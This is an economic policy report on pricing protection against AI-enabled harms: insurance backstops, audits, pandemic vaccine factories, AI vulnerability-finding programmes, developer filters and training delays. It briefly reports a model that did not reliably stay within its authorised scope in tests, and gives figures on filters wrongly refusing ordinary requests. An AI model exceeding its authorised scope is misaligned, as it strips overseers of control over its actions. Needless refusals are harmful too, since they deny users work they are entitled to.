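Governments sometimes share losses that private insurers won't cover alone. After the September 11 attacks, many American insurers stopped covering terrorism. In 2002 Congress created a programme that requires insurers to offer this cover and pays 80% of an insurer's losses above a deductible. The programme caps total losses at $100 billion a year, about 3% of the loss in the payments scenario.

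The terrorism programme can cover cyberattacks, but only if the government certifies them as terrorism. Ordinary ransomware attacks and accidents wouldn't qualify. In 2022 the US Treasury asked for public comment on whether catastrophic cyber losses need a similar programme. Hindustan Times reports that some in the industry now want the government to cover AI developers' liabilities too.

The best argument for a public backstop is that a government can borrow after a disaster and spread the cost over decades, while an insurer has to keep money ready. The main danger is that companies stop worrying about losses that taxpayers will cover. The terrorism insurance programme charges insurers nothing in advance, and after an attack the government recovers money through a general surcharge on policyholders, which would be the same for careful and careless companies.

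An advance premium based on risk would avoid this problem. In the earlier example, suppose the government covered all losses above the company's $10 billion of assets. A fair premium would be 1% of $90 billion, or $900 million a year. The safeguard that costs $200 million and halves the chance of disaster would lower the premium by $450 million, so the company would buy it. The government would have to estimate the 1% chance of disaster and notice when a safeguard changed it. Carpenter and colleagues argue that a government that may end up paying for AI disasters needs such estimates anyway.

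Another model is nuclear power, where American law has capped reactor operators' liability since 1957. Each operator must buy private insurance, and if an accident costs more than the insurance covers, the operators of all the country's large reactors contribute to a shared fund. The insurance and the fund together provide about $16 billion, and Congress decides who pays for any damage beyond that.

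The cap reduces an operator's reason to prevent the worst accidents, as limited liability does. But the shared fund gives each operator a reason to care about safety at its competitors. A similar fund for AI developers would make each one pay when criminals misused a rival's model, so they might start checking one another's safeguards. There are far fewer leading AI developers than reactors, so each would have to contribute much more to reach the same total.

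### Checking before the harm

Audits can work even when a disaster would bankrupt the company, because the auditor checks its safeguards beforehand. In the first example, the company is $1 million a year better off if it spends $1 million on security rather than the required $3 million. If an audit detects this one time in four, the penalty must exceed $4 million to make underspending unprofitable. The company can afford that penalty, but it might not be able to pay for the disaster.

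According to Hindustan Times, insurers often test an AI system in simulations before they insure it, which amounts to an audit. But a company that chooses and pays its own auditor may prefer a lenient one. An auditor can also confirm that a developer installed a safeguard without knowing how much it reduces misuse. A badly designed audit could therefore cost companies money while barely reducing the risk.

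### The case against heavier obligations

Fixed costs weigh most on small companies. GovAI's figures imply that an average British business loses about $2,200 a year to cybercrime. Even if other people lost four times as much from the same attacks, the total would be about $11,000, so a compulsory yearly audit that cost $15,000 would cost more than it could save. Some small businesses have far more at stake, such as a software company whose product runs in thousands of hospitals. This is a good argument for exempting most small companies, though not those few, but a weak argument against auditing the largest AI developers.

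Heavy liability could also slow defenders. Suppose a model would prevent $30 billion of losses and cause $10 billion, while its developer earned $5 billion from it. Releasing the model would benefit society, but a developer liable for all the harm would withhold it, because most of the benefit goes to other people. Defensive tools seem to be valuable, since a ransomware attack that gets as far as stealing and encrypting data can cost 1,000 times as much as one the victim detects early, according to the insurer Allianz Commercial, as reported by IT-Online. That comparison doesn't show how often AI enables early detection, but it suggests that rules should let security teams keep using capable models, for instance by restricting access to vetted users instead of withdrawing a model.

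Proving that AI caused a loss may be the hardest problem for liability. An executive at the insurer Axa XL told a conference that after a breach "we may never know for sure" whether the attackers used AI, according to Fakti.bg's *Insurers argue over who will bear the risk of artificial intelligence*. Even if investigators knew that AI had helped, they might not know which model the attackers used, or whether they would have succeeded without it. Courts might then hold the wealthiest developer liable, or hold no one liable. Audits and required safeguards avoid this problem because a regulator can check them without tracing an attack to a model.

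## What protection against pandemics costs and achieves

Private companies have little reason to prepare for pandemics, because they earn only a small part of what their products are worth to society. *Calculating the Costs and Benefits of Advance Preparations for Future Pandemics* (Glennerster, Snyder and Tan, 2023) cites research that in early 2021 the capacity to make one more course of COVID-19 vaccine a year was worth about $5,800 to society, although the vaccines sold for between $6 and $40. Governments therefore have to pay for most protection. They can try to stop attacks, for instance by making companies screen DNA orders. They can also limit the damage from any pandemic, natural or deliberate, with early detection, faster vaccines, protective equipment and cleaner indoor air.

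The White House's *American Pandemic Preparedness* (2021) is a plan to spend $65.3 billion over 7 to 10 years, on top of existing programmes. It includes preliminary costs for each part, which allow a rough comparison. The last column gives the break-even risk reduction for each part.

| Part of the plan | Total cost | Cost per year | American loss it could reduce, per year | Share it must remove |
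|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biosafety and biosecurity (the closest match for DNA screening) | $2.0 billion | $200–290 million | $13 billion | About 2% |
| Early warning | $3.1 billion | $310–440 million | $150 billion | 0.2–0.3% |
| Vaccines | $24.2 billion | $2.4–3.5 billion | $150 billion | About 2% |
| Protective equipment and safer buildings | $3.1 billion | $310–440 million | $150 billion | 0.2–0.3% |

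The $13 billion is the American share of Righetti's estimate of the added risk from AI, with each death valued at the full cost per death of COVID-19. The $150 billion covers natural pandemics and doesn't depend on AI. It is Cutler and Summers' $16 trillion multiplied by the yearly chance of a pandemic at least as severe as COVID-19, which Glennerster and colleagues put at about 1%.

### Screening orders for DNA

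Biologists can order custom-made DNA from companies. A company that screens its orders compares each requested sequence with those of known dangerous organisms and checks who the customer is before shipping. In Righetti's model, screening would be one of the practical obstacles a capable attacker has to get past. If it stopped half of the people who now get past these obstacles, expected deaths would also fall by half, with or without AI.

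Nobody knows whether screening orders would stop half of attempted attacks or almost none, because attempts are too rare to measure its effect. Inspectors can place test orders and count how many companies refuse them, but an attacker needs only one supplier that will fill the order. As with AI developers' safeguards, a rule that binds every supplier should work better than voluntary promises.

Screening can't help with a natural outbreak, or with an attacker who already has the organism. AI models' refusals of dangerous biological requests can't help with a natural outbreak either. The case for screening therefore depends on how many people would attempt an attack. If would-be attackers are a tenth as common as Righetti assumes, the break-even share rises from about 2% to about 20%. Without any contribution from AI, it would be roughly 10%. Screening alone should cost less than the $2.0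 billion, which also covers laboratory safety and detecting weapons programmes.

### Finding an outbreak early

Sequencing reads the genetic material in a sample, so it can reveal a virus that nobody was looking for. The White House proposed sequencing samples from patients with unexplained fevers in the United States and abroad. It also proposed sequencing samples from wastewater, which carries traces of infections in people who haven't seen a doctor.

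Early detection is valuable because outbreaks grow exponentially. If infections double every four days, finding an outbreak 12 days sooner means finding it at an eighth of the size. But there may be little time to contain it. In 2003, one person in a Hong Kong hotel infected ten others with SARS, and six of them took international flights. Outbreaks followed in Hanoi, Singapore and Toronto within days of Hong Kong's first reported case, as Madhav and colleagues recount. Even when detection comes too late to contain a disease, it lets vaccine developers start sooner.

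The evidence that surveillance can detect a virus is stronger than the evidence that detection changes what happens next. During the COVID-19 pandemic, researchers detected new variants early in airline passengers, but the world had been slow to act on the first warning. A month after the World Health Organization declared an international emergency, its emergency fund and a United Nations fund had together allocated only $23.9 million, according to Diplomatic Courier's *Fixing the Broken Pandemic Financing System*. The piece, whose contributors had worked with an independent panel that reviewed the response, argues that preparation achieves little unless governments can activate it quickly.

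Surveillance also tends to be weakest where it is most needed. Armed conflict can shut down reporting and let a disease spread unseen for longer. Wastewater sampling misses people who aren't connected to sewers, and it adds least when a disease makes its first victims so ill that doctors notice anyway.

### What the next pandemics are expected to cost

Of these measures, vaccine factories have the most detailed cost-benefit study. In the COVID-19 pandemic, it took about two years from the discovery of the disease to produce enough vaccine for 70% of the world's people. Most of that time went to expanding production rather than finding or approving a vaccine. Glennerster and colleagues therefore estimate the value of building the factories in advance.

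They first estimate how much pandemics will cost. They take the relative sizes of epidemics from records going back to 1600, and their frequency from the last 20 years of those records, 7 of which had an epidemic large enough to detect. They set the yearly death rate of the worst possible pandemic at that of the 1918 influenza, which they assume killed 100 million people. They value each death at $1.3 million, a world average.

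To estimate lost output, they fit a curve to five epidemics, including Ebola, COVID-19 and the 1918 influenza:

**yearly output lost, as a percentage of world GDP = 2.09 × (yearly deaths per 1,000 people)^0.46**

A pandemic that kills ten times as many people a year therefore costs about three times as much output. They set the cost of lost schooling at 72% of lost output, the ratio for COVID-19. Five epidemics are very few for fitting a curve, but lost output and schooling make up only 27% of the total:

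| Kind of loss | Yearly cost |
|---|---|
| Deaths | $519 billion |
| Lost output | $112 billion |
| Lost schooling | $81 billion |
| Total | $712 billion |

Glennerster and colleagues' figure of $712 billion a year is the constant yearly sum with the same present value, $17.8 trillion, as the losses they expect from pandemics. They assume that losses grow as people get richer, so the expected loss in the first year is lower, about $427 billion. They also say that losses could exceed $2.1 trillion a year on pessimistic but plausible assumptions. That figure comes from lowering the discount rate from 4% to 2%, not from assuming more frequent or deadlier pandemics, so the first-year loss is still about $427 billion.

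At $1.3 million per death, the first-year figure implies about 240,000 deaths a year, a tenth of the average in the simulation by Madhav and colleagues. The study's estimate of the danger is therefore fairly conservative.

### What ready factories would add

The programme would build enough factories to make 24 billion extra courses of vaccine a year. A third of the capacity would be for mRNA vaccines, which give the body's cells genetic instructions for making part of a virus. Capacity for one course a year costs $1.50 for these vaccines and $3 for other types:

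**8 billion × $1.50 + 16 billion × $3 = $60 billion**

Maintenance would cost another $5 billion a year.

The goal is to vaccinate 70% of the world, about 5.5 billion people, within six months. The programme needs much more capacity than it would take to make vaccines for that many people, because governments would have to assign factories to vaccines before knowing which ones work. In the model, only 30% of capacity is already assigned to a vaccine that succeeds. Factories can switch another 40% to a successful vaccine, after two months for mRNA vaccines and six for other types, and the remaining 30% is useless.

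Glennerster and colleagues compare this with waiting until a pandemic starts and then building capacity as fast as possible, reaching 4.5 billion courses a year. The table gives present values up to the end of the next pandemic that is at least half as intense as COVID-19.

| | With factories ready | Without | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm that vaccines prevent | $785 billion | $246 billion | $539 billion |
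| Cost, after rental income | $50 billion | $15 billion | $35 billion |
| Net benefit | $735 billion | $231 billion | $504 billion |

The factories bring the 70% target forward by about seven months, and the benefit is about 15 times the extra cost. The next such pandemic has an expected cost of $8.4 trillion in present value. The programme would break even if it prevented 0.4% of that loss, and in the model it prevents about 6%.

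Glennerster and colleagues find a large gain from preparing even though they expect a pandemic like COVID-19 only once in 105 years, whereas Madhav and colleagues suggest that the benefits might be only modest compared with the cost if severe pandemics came just once a century. The programme Glennerster and colleagues studied would break even if pandemics were about a twentieth as likely as they assume. When they varied their main assumptions one at a time, within ranges they considered reasonable, the gain never fell below $288 billion.

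In the model, spending $30 billion on the programme at the start gains $303 billion compared with waiting. A second $30 billion adds $201 billion, and another $53 billion adds a further $201 billion. Returns diminish, but even the larger programme is worth the money.

The risk from AI adds only slightly to the case for building the factories, even for someone very worried about it. At $1.3 million per death, Righetti's estimate of 12,000 added deaths a year would cost about $16 billion, raising the first-year loss of $427 billion by about 4%. Using the rough mean of 50,000 deaths would raise it by 15%. A government that completely doubts the AI estimates should therefore still want the factories.

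The results also give a rough value for early detection. If speeding up vaccination by seven months is worth $539 billion, each week gained is worth about $18 billion to the world. The White House's whole early-warning budget was $3.1 billion, so a system that reliably gained a week would easily justify its cost.

A country can benefit from preparing for pandemics without an international agreement. Glennerster and colleagues estimate that the United States would gain $61 billion, or $183 per person, from a programme of its own. Scaled by population, the upfront cost would be about $2.5 billion. Brazil would gain $15 billion. But each country that prepares early leaves more emergency supplies for the others, which gives every government a reason to hope that another will go first.

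### Where the vaccine estimate is optimistic

In the model, all harm ends once 70% of people are vaccinated, which didn't happen with COVID-19. Glennerster, Che and colleagues, in *Investing in Vaccines to Mitigate Harm from COVID-19 and Future Pandemics*, acknowledge that protection faded and that the vaccines blocked less transmission than health officials had hoped. The vaccines still prevented more than 14 million deaths in their first year of use. The earlier study also allows for some shortfall by crediting vaccination with only half of the harm it could otherwise prevent. Lowering that share to 30% reduces the gain to $288 billion.

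The assumption about rental income seems harder to defend. In the model, renting the factories out for routine vaccine production between pandemics recovers 70% of their cost. But the 24 billion courses are meant to be capacity beyond what routine vaccination needs. At their peak, the world's mRNA factories made 580 million doses a month, or about 3.5 billion two-dose courses a year, and owners were reportedly closing some of them once demand fell. If nobody rented the new factories, the extra cost would rise from $35 billion to about $137 billion, but the net gain would still be about $400 billion.

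Reserved capacity can also fail when governments need it. Emergent BioSolutions had contracts to hold vaccine capacity in reserve, but contamination prevented it from supplying Johnson & Johnson's COVID-19 vaccine as planned. Glennerster and colleagues propose reducing this risk by encouraging reserved factories to make other vaccines in the meantime. The White House also rejected keeping factories idle. In 2022 Germany contracted with five manufacturers to maintain production that they could quickly redirect.

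Even perfect vaccine manufacturing would not stop some outbreaks. In the model, there is a 20% chance that no vaccine works, and there is still no vaccine against HIV after decades of research. Vaccines also do little against a disease that infects most people before regulators can approve one.

### Masks and cleaner air

Protective equipment and cleaner air can work before anyone has identified the disease, because they don't depend on which respiratory virus is spreading. Masks filter the air people breathe, while ventilation and filters remove infectious particles from a room. These measures could protect people during the months before a vaccine arrives.

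In a trial in Bangladesh, handing out free surgical masks reduced symptomatic infections, confirmed by blood tests, by more than 11%, although many people didn't wear them. The value of such a reduction depends on how contagious the disease is. If masks cut transmission by 11%, then in the simplest textbook model the share of people infected would fall from 69% to 59% for a disease with a reproduction number of 1.7, but only from 94% to 91% for one with a reproduction number of 3. Stopping the epidemic's growth would require cutting transmission by 41% in the first case and 67% in the second, so controlling a very contagious disease requires several measures at once.

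The trial provides evidence about masks, not about air filters in buildings. It is much easier to show that a filter removes particles from a room than to show that filters reduce infections across a city, where people also meet in homes and buses. Neither masks nor filters would do much against diseases that spread through food, water or insect bites. Ebola spreads mainly through contact with body fluids, so protective clothing helps nurses but cleaner air does little.

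The $3.1 billion in the White House plan is only about $9 per American. That could pay for research and for refitting some high-risk buildings, but not for cleaner air in most schools and offices. A national programme costing $10 billion a year would have to cut the $150 billion loss by about 7% to break even. That still seems achievable, though the evidence doesn't establish it.

### What governments have budgeted

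When the White House published its plan in September 2021, it asked Congress for at least $15 billion immediately (ASCP, *Biden Administration Seeking $65B For Future Pandemic Preparedness*, 2021). It later sought $88 billion over five years (CSIS, *A Fireside Chat with Dr. Raj Panjabi on the National Biodefense Strategy*). In July 2021, an independent panel asked G20 governments for at least $75 billion in additional international funding over five years, or $15 billion a year (G20, 2021). That would at least double existing spending, according to the National Academy of Medicine's *G20 High Level Independent Panel Releases Report on Financing the Global Commons*.

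The panel's $15 billion a year is about 3.5% of the $427 billion first-year loss, so the spending would have to prevent about that share of the loss to pay for itself. Devex reported that the panel itself compared the sum with the cost of a major pandemic to government budgets, which could be 700 times as high. That comparison leaves out how likely such a pandemic is. If one comes once a century, the spending would have to prevent about one in seven of them to pay for itself through savings to government budgets alone.

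American budgets have been much smaller than these proposals. The main agency is the Administration for Strategic Preparedness and Response (ASPR), which develops, buys and stockpiles vaccines and drugs for emergencies. The table's figures, in millions of dollars, come from ASPR's *FY 2027 President’s Budget Request*.

| Programme | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced development of vaccines and drugs (BARDA) | 1,015 | 1,050 | 654 |
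| Purchases of new products (Project BioShield) | 825 | 850 | 725 |
| Strategic National Stockpile | 980 | 1,000 | 938 |
| Pandemic influenza | 308 | 308 | 308 |
| Pandemic preparedness and biodefense | 10 | 10 | 327 |
| Hospital preparedness grants | 240 | 240 | 0 |
| Medical Reserve Corps | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Whole agency | 3,628 | 3,693 | 3,337 |

ASPR's summary repeats the 2025 total for 2026, but the amounts in its operating plan (ASPR, 2026) add up to $3,693 million, which matches the stated cut of $356 million. About $105 million of the cut to BARDA is for salaries that move to another budget line, but the remaining cut is still more than a quarter. Pandemic preparedness gets a large increase, but the main increase ASPR describes is for making and storing drug ingredients in the United States, which would help more with shortages of existing medicines than with a new virus.

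The administration would also end the Medical Reserve Corps, which has more than 260,000 volunteers and costs the agency about $24 per volunteer each year. Losing the corps and the hospital grants could weaken the response to any outbreak, which depends on having people to give vaccines and beds for patients.

These are requests, and Congress may reject them. Congress had passed only temporary funding by late September 2026, according to Steptoe's *The Topline* (2026). The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released its last five spending bills for 2027 on November 16.

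ASPR's *Public Health Emergency Medical Countermeasures Enterprise Multiyear Budget* (2026) estimates that the country needs $66.9 billion for medical countermeasures from 2025 to 2029. Funding would fall $33.5 billion short of that if it stayed at the level proposed for 2026. For 2027, the report estimates that BARDA's work, including BioShield and pandemic influenza, needs $13.7 billion. The administration had asked for about $1.7 billion for the same programmes.

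Closing the gap would cost about $11 billion a year from 2027 to 2029. If reducing the $150 billion expected American loss were the only benefit, the spending would have to cut that loss by about 7% to be worthwhile. But ASPR's officials calculated the need "without regard to competing priorities", so their estimate is closer to a list of everything useful than to a case for buying all of it. The estimate for BARDA also rises nearly eightfold in one year, an increase that would be hard to spend well. Prashant Yadav of the Council on Foreign Relations told CIDRAP (*Federal health agencies say they need a big funding bump*) that the budget lacks a cohesive plan and that scattered responsibility keeps the government from setting clear priorities.

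Pandemic protection competes with other health needs for money. The Senate's bill for 2027 would raise the State Department's global health funding by 3%, to $9.7 billion, and the whole increase would go to the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria, according to KFF's *Senate Committee on Appropriations Releases FY 2027 Department of State, Foreign Operations* (2026). Money for the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, which funds vaccines against future epidemics, would be available for only one year, although vaccine factories take much longer to plan and build.

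The vaccine factories would cost about $4,000 per year of life saved, counting only the deaths they prevent. That is about a third of the world's average income per person, but several times the average in the poorest countries. Governments of the poorest countries could reasonably spend on fighting malaria and childhood diseases first and leave the factories to richer countries, which would gain enough to justify paying for them on their own.

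## What cyber defences and AI developers' safeguards cost and achieve

Like vaccine factories, shared cyber defences can be worth their cost even if AI adds little to the danger, because repairing a software flaw also protects against attackers who don't use AI. Safeguards on an AI model prevent only the harm that people would otherwise do with that model.

### AI that finds and repairs flaws

DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, ran a contest called the AI Cyber Challenge from 2023 to 2025. Teams built systems that use language models to find and patch flaws in open-source software without human help. The organisers planted flaws in real programs and counted how many the systems found and fixed. *SoK* (2026), an academic review of the contest, notes that open-source software, whose code anyone can read and reuse, underpins critical infrastructure and is still difficult to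 repair at scale. The prizes totalled $29.5 million, according to DARPA (2024), and Nextgov's *DARPA unveils winners of AI challenge to boost critical infrastructure cybersecurity* (2025) reports another $1.4 million to help put the tools into use.

| | Semifinal, August 2024 | Final, August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Planted flaws found | 22 (37%) | 54 (86%) |
| Planted flaws patched | 15 (25%) | 43 (68%) |
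| Real flaws found | 1 | 18 |

The percentages for the final are based on the 63 challenges reported in ARPA-H's *Challenge showcases AI’s power to secure America’s health care*. DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* counts 70 planted flaws, which lowers the percentages to 77% and 61%. The systems improved greatly in a year on either count.

The teams in the final of DARPA's competition spent $359,000 on computing and language models. They patched 43 planted flaws and supplied 11 patches for real ones, at a cost of about $6,600 per patch. That is modest, since companies sometimes pay outside researchers hundreds of thousands of dollars for reporting one flaw. DARPA's average of about $152 per successful task understates the cost of a repair. It implies about 2,400 successful tasks, but the systems found only 72 different flaws, so most of those tasks were duplicates or partial steps, such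 as proving that a flaw exists.

The contest would repay its $30.9 million by lowering the chance of another $10 billion worm like NotPetya by 0.3 percentage points, even if it had no other benefit. It could easily have done so, but nobody has measured whether it did. That figure leaves out the cost of DARPA's staff, the teams' own costs, and the $350,000 in model credits that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI each gave, according to The Record's *AI Cyber Challenge winners at DEF CON 2025* (2025).

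The systems took 45 minutes on average to write a patch. In Infosecurity Magazine's *#DEFCON*, an official from ARPA-H, the American health research agency that helped run the contest, says that health care takes 491 days on average to patch a flaw, compared with 60 to 90 days in other sectors. Writing patches faster removes only a small part of the delay for a hospital.

### Early access for defenders

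In April 2026, Anthropic began giving selected defenders access to Claude Mythos Preview before any public release. It committed up to $100 million in usage credits to the scheme, Project Glasswing, according to Quartz (2026). Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), a progress report from May, says about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Even if the partners had used every credit by then, each serious flaw would have cost less than $10,000 in credits on average. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced access for about 150 more organisations in June.

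Companies can quickly fix flaws in code they own. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic has fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems.

Progress has been much slower in open-source software, which often depends on volunteers. Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, and by late May it had reported 530 serious flaws, of which maintainers had patched 75. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reports that by November Anthropic's count had reached 37,966 findings of all severities, but its public records listed only 217 (0.6%) as fixed. Only 15 of those fixes had come since September. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security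 Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) reports that Anthropic says it doesn't have enough people to check the findings.

Counts of the fixes conflict. Garrity's *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026) found that Anthropic's dashboard listed 421 patched flaws in September, while its detailed ledger listed 202. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) gives 629 at the end of November. Neither Garrity nor Anthropic is neutral, since Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells data on software flaws, and Anthropic sells the model. The ledger also omits much of the benefit, since Mozilla alone made 271 fixes, more than the ledger's total.

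Volunteers have to sort through the reports, and many of the reported flaws are less serious than they look. Of the flaws that both Claude and maintainers had rated, Claude called 91.5% high or critical, but maintainers agreed on only 51.3%. The maintainer of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, examined 34 reports and concluded that 19 didn't describe vulnerabilities.

Extra money might therefore achieve more if spent on repairs rather than searching. In November, 4,866 reported flaws were waiting for a fix. If each needed three days of a maintainer's time at $1,000 a day, clearing the backlog would cost about $15 million, less than a sixth of Anthropic's credits. The three days are a guess, but even if the repairs cost several times this estimate, they would still cost less than the search.

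The benefit of fixing so many flaws is hard to measure. In one monthly series of patches tracked by Brinqa, a security company, the number rose from 167 just after Glasswing began to 966 in September, while the number of flaws that attackers were already exploiting stayed between zero and two. These counts could mean that defenders are finding flaws before attackers do, or that they are fixing flaws that attackers would never have used.

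The time available for repairs is also shrinking. Halstead and Righetti cite a test in which Mythos produced working demonstrations of attacks for 18 of 21 recently disclosed Windows flaws, the first within 31 minutes of the patch's release. From January 2027, Anthropic will publish serious flaws 30 days after reporting them, instead of 90, and others after 45 days, according to its *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026). It is shortening the deadline because it thinks other models are increasingly likely to find the same flaws, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Cuts Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days For Serious Bugs* (2026). A shorter deadline puts pressure on slow companies, but if a volunteer misses it, attackers learn about a flaw they can still exploit.

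### Safer code, backups and public agencies

C and C++ allow mistakes that let a program write outside the memory meant for it, and an attacker can sometimes use that to take control. Microsoft and Google have each traced about 70% of serious flaws in major products to such mistakes. WannaCry and NotPetya exploited one in software for a file-sharing protocol that dated from 1983 and that Microsoft had advised against using since 2014. Languages such as Rust prevent most mistakes of this kind.

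If rewriting old code cost $20 a line, replacing the 54 million lines that the DARPA finalists analysed would cost about $1.1 billion, roughly 3,000 times what they spent on their search. But a search misses some flaws and has to be repeated, whereas a rewrite permanently removes most flaws of this type. Google has reduced the share of memory flaws in Android mainly by writing new code in safer languages, which costs much less than replacing everything. AI could also make rewriting cheaper. According to Mathur, Anthropic is already using Claude to help replace outside software with its own. Because a rewrite can introduce new mistakes, it makes most sense for old code that is exposed to the internet.

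Backups and manual procedures reduce the damage from an attack, however it starts. In December 2015, hackers cut the power to about 225,000 Ukrainian customers, and staff restored it within hours by operating the switches by hand. Deliberately keeping a backup offline makes recovery less dependent on luck. The shipping company Maersk recovered from NotPetya partly because a power cut in Ghana happened to have disconnected the last good copy of a database it needed to rebuild its network.

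Suppose a hospital group has a 2% chance each year of an attack that stops its computers for 20 days, at a cost of $2 million a day. The expected loss is $800,000 a year. If offline backups and practice with paper records cut the stoppage to five days, they reduce the expected loss by $600,000 a year, and the group should be willing to pay up to that much for them. Any deaths they prevent would justify paying more.

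National agencies warn companies about attacks, help victims recover and set standards for government systems. The main American agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, had a budget of roughly $3 billion a year in the mid-2020s. GovAI estimates that businesses and public bodies worldwide lose about $200 billion a year to cybercrime. If America's share of these losses matches its share of world GDP, it loses about $52 billion a year, and the agency would have to prevent about 6% of that to break even. The agency also works to prevent spying and blackouts, which the estimate leaves out. Nobody knows how many attacks its warnings prevent.

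### What safeguards cost a developer

A developer can train a model to refuse dangerous requests, and can add filters that check users' requests and the model's answers. Filters use computing power and sometimes block legitimate work. In early 2025 Anthropic reported that its filters, aimed mainly at chemical and biological weapons, raised the computing cost of running its model by 23.7% and made it refuse an extra 0.38% of ordinary requests. A year later, it reported a version that added about 1% to computing costs and refused about 0.05% of requests. These are the company's own measurements, but they suggest that developers can quickly reduce both the computing power filters use and the legitimate work they block.

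Cyber requests are harder to sort, because a security tester and a criminal may ask for the same thing. Developers can check the person instead of the request, as Anthropic does with a verification programme that lets approved security professionals work without some of the usual restrictions. Monitoring can also deter customers who don't want a supplier to store their data. *Anthropic Details Response to Security Incidents, Unveils Enterprise Safeguards* (Kovacs, 2026) describes a system meant to detect misuse automatically while retaining no customer data.

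The worm survey by Halstead and Righetti also asked about the value of such restrictions. First-wave respondents compared two policies with the release of an unrestricted open-weight model:

- **Restricted release with safeguards.** Users can reach the model only through the developer's servers. The model refuses to find flaws or write exploits, and the developer protects its parameters (its "weights") well enough to stop most individual hackers from stealing them.
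- **A four-month head start.** Microsoft, Meta, Apple, Google and three vetted groups of security researchers get an unrestricted version, while the public gets one with safeguards. After four months, anyone can download the unrestricted model.

The median expert and the median superforecaster thought that each policy would lower the chance of a worm causing more than $10 billion of damage. But respondents disagreed widely about how much, and some thought the effect would be small. The survey does not show which policy is better.

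Respondents expected safeguards to stop mainly unskilled attackers. Several feared that a capable group would steal the weights and sell exploits to others. They also doubted that a developer could reliably tell criminals from researchers. Many thought four months was too short to fix so much software, and some argued that the later open release would cancel much of the benefit. Glasswing's backlog supports the doubt about timing, at least for open-source projects.

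The safeguards in the survey's scenario were cheap. Each developer would have half of one employee's time to watch for failures and two people on call to fix them, which would cost about $2.5 million a year at $1 million per full-time employee. The scenario also assumed that no open-weight model would be meaningfully better than the best one available in August 2024. That assumption is out of date, and safeguards are worth much less if an attacker can download a similar model without them.

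### How long one developer's restraint lasts

Halstead and Righetti cite a 2025 estimate that open-weight models were about six months behind the best restricted ones. In November 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, put the gap between American and Chinese models at six to twelve months, according to Mathur. That is a slightly different comparison, but many of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese. When an unrestricted model catches up, attackers can switch to it, so the direct benefit of a safeguard is roughly:

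**harm prevented = added risk per year × share removed × years until an unrestricted equivalent appears**

If the added risk is $10 billion a year, a safeguard that halves it for six months prevents $2.5 billion of losses. Assuming the safeguard works for five years raises that estimate to $25 billion. Halstead and Righetti therefore suggest that developers count harm only over the first 6 to 12 months when deciding which capabilities require precautions. They also warn that laws based on the amount of computing used to train a model may miss models that catch up later, because developers keep finding ways to reach the same performance with less computing.

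The formula leaves out the benefit of repairs made during the delay. If six months of work lowered the later open-weight model's added risk from $10 billion a year to $7 billion, that would save another $3 billion in the first year after its release. Each new restricted model may also be more dangerous than any model people can download, in which case safeguards continue to delay attackers' access to the most dangerous capabilities. A rival's model with weak safeguards reduces this benefit, because attackers may be able to use it without waiting for an open release.

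### A break-even case for one safeguard

Take a filter on a model that meets the worm survey's test of capability. All the inputs below are assumptions chosen to show the method:

1. Without the filter, the model would add $3 billion a year to expected losses from worms, near the middle of the $1 billion to $10 billion range on a logarithmic scale.
2. An unrestricted equivalent appears after six months, and the filter prevents nothing after that.
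3. The developer spends $5 billion on running the model during those months, and the filter adds 1%, or $50 million.
4. Customers make 100 billion requests. The filter wrongly blocks 0.05% of them, and each mistake costs the customer $2, for a total of $100 million.
5. The work takes 200 employees at $1 million a year each, or $100 million for six months.
6. The filter keeps some defenders from using the model, and they suffer $200 million of losses that they would have prevented.
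7. The filter has no effect on other crimes, biological risk or repairs.

The total cost is $450 million. The model would add $1.5 billion of losses in six months, so the filter must prevent 30% of them to break even. If it prevented half, society would gain a net $300 million.

| What changes | Share of the added worm risk the filter must remove |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 30% |
| Added risk is $10 billion a year | 9% |
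| Added risk is $1 billion a year | 90% |
| An equivalent appears after three months, but the costs last six | 60% |
| Computing costs and wrongly blocked requests match Anthropic's 2025 filters | Can't break even |
| The filter also prevents 1% of the added cybercrime in the estimate by Anterola and colleagues | About 7% |

The last row matters because the added cybercrime in that estimate is so large, at $67.9 billion a year. Preventing 1% of it for six months would save about $340 million, three-quarters of the filter's cost. A filter that looks poor value against worms alone might therefore be very good value if it also makes ordinary fraud slightly harder. But fraudsters mostly need help with ordinary writing, which is hard to block without inconveniencing other users.

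### What a delay costs

Developers can also delay training and releases. OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks in August 2026 and held back its largest planned training run until August 28. In September it paused training again and shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in tests. In November Anthropic postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to better protect its weights and improve the model's alignment with human values. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the decision.

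Neither company appears to have published an estimate of what these decisions cost. Anthropic moved more than 100 additional employees to safety work. At $1 million each, that would cost about $100 million a year, though the real loss is what those people would otherwise have produced. HuffPost Greece's *Anthropic* (2026), which covered the announcement, reports that the company's shares were up 8% at the time. The rise may have had other causes, but it is not evidence that investors considered the delay a disaster.

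Suppose a new model would earn its developer $10 billion of extra profit a year and give users another $20 billion of benefits beyond what they pay. Delaying its release by six weeks would then cost the developer about $1.2 billion in profit and users about $2.3 billion in benefits. Society would lose less than the combined $3.5 billion, because some of the profit would go to rivals and some users would manage with a rival's model. The company can also use its idle computers for other work, and starting the training six weeks late doesn't have to delay the release by six weeks.

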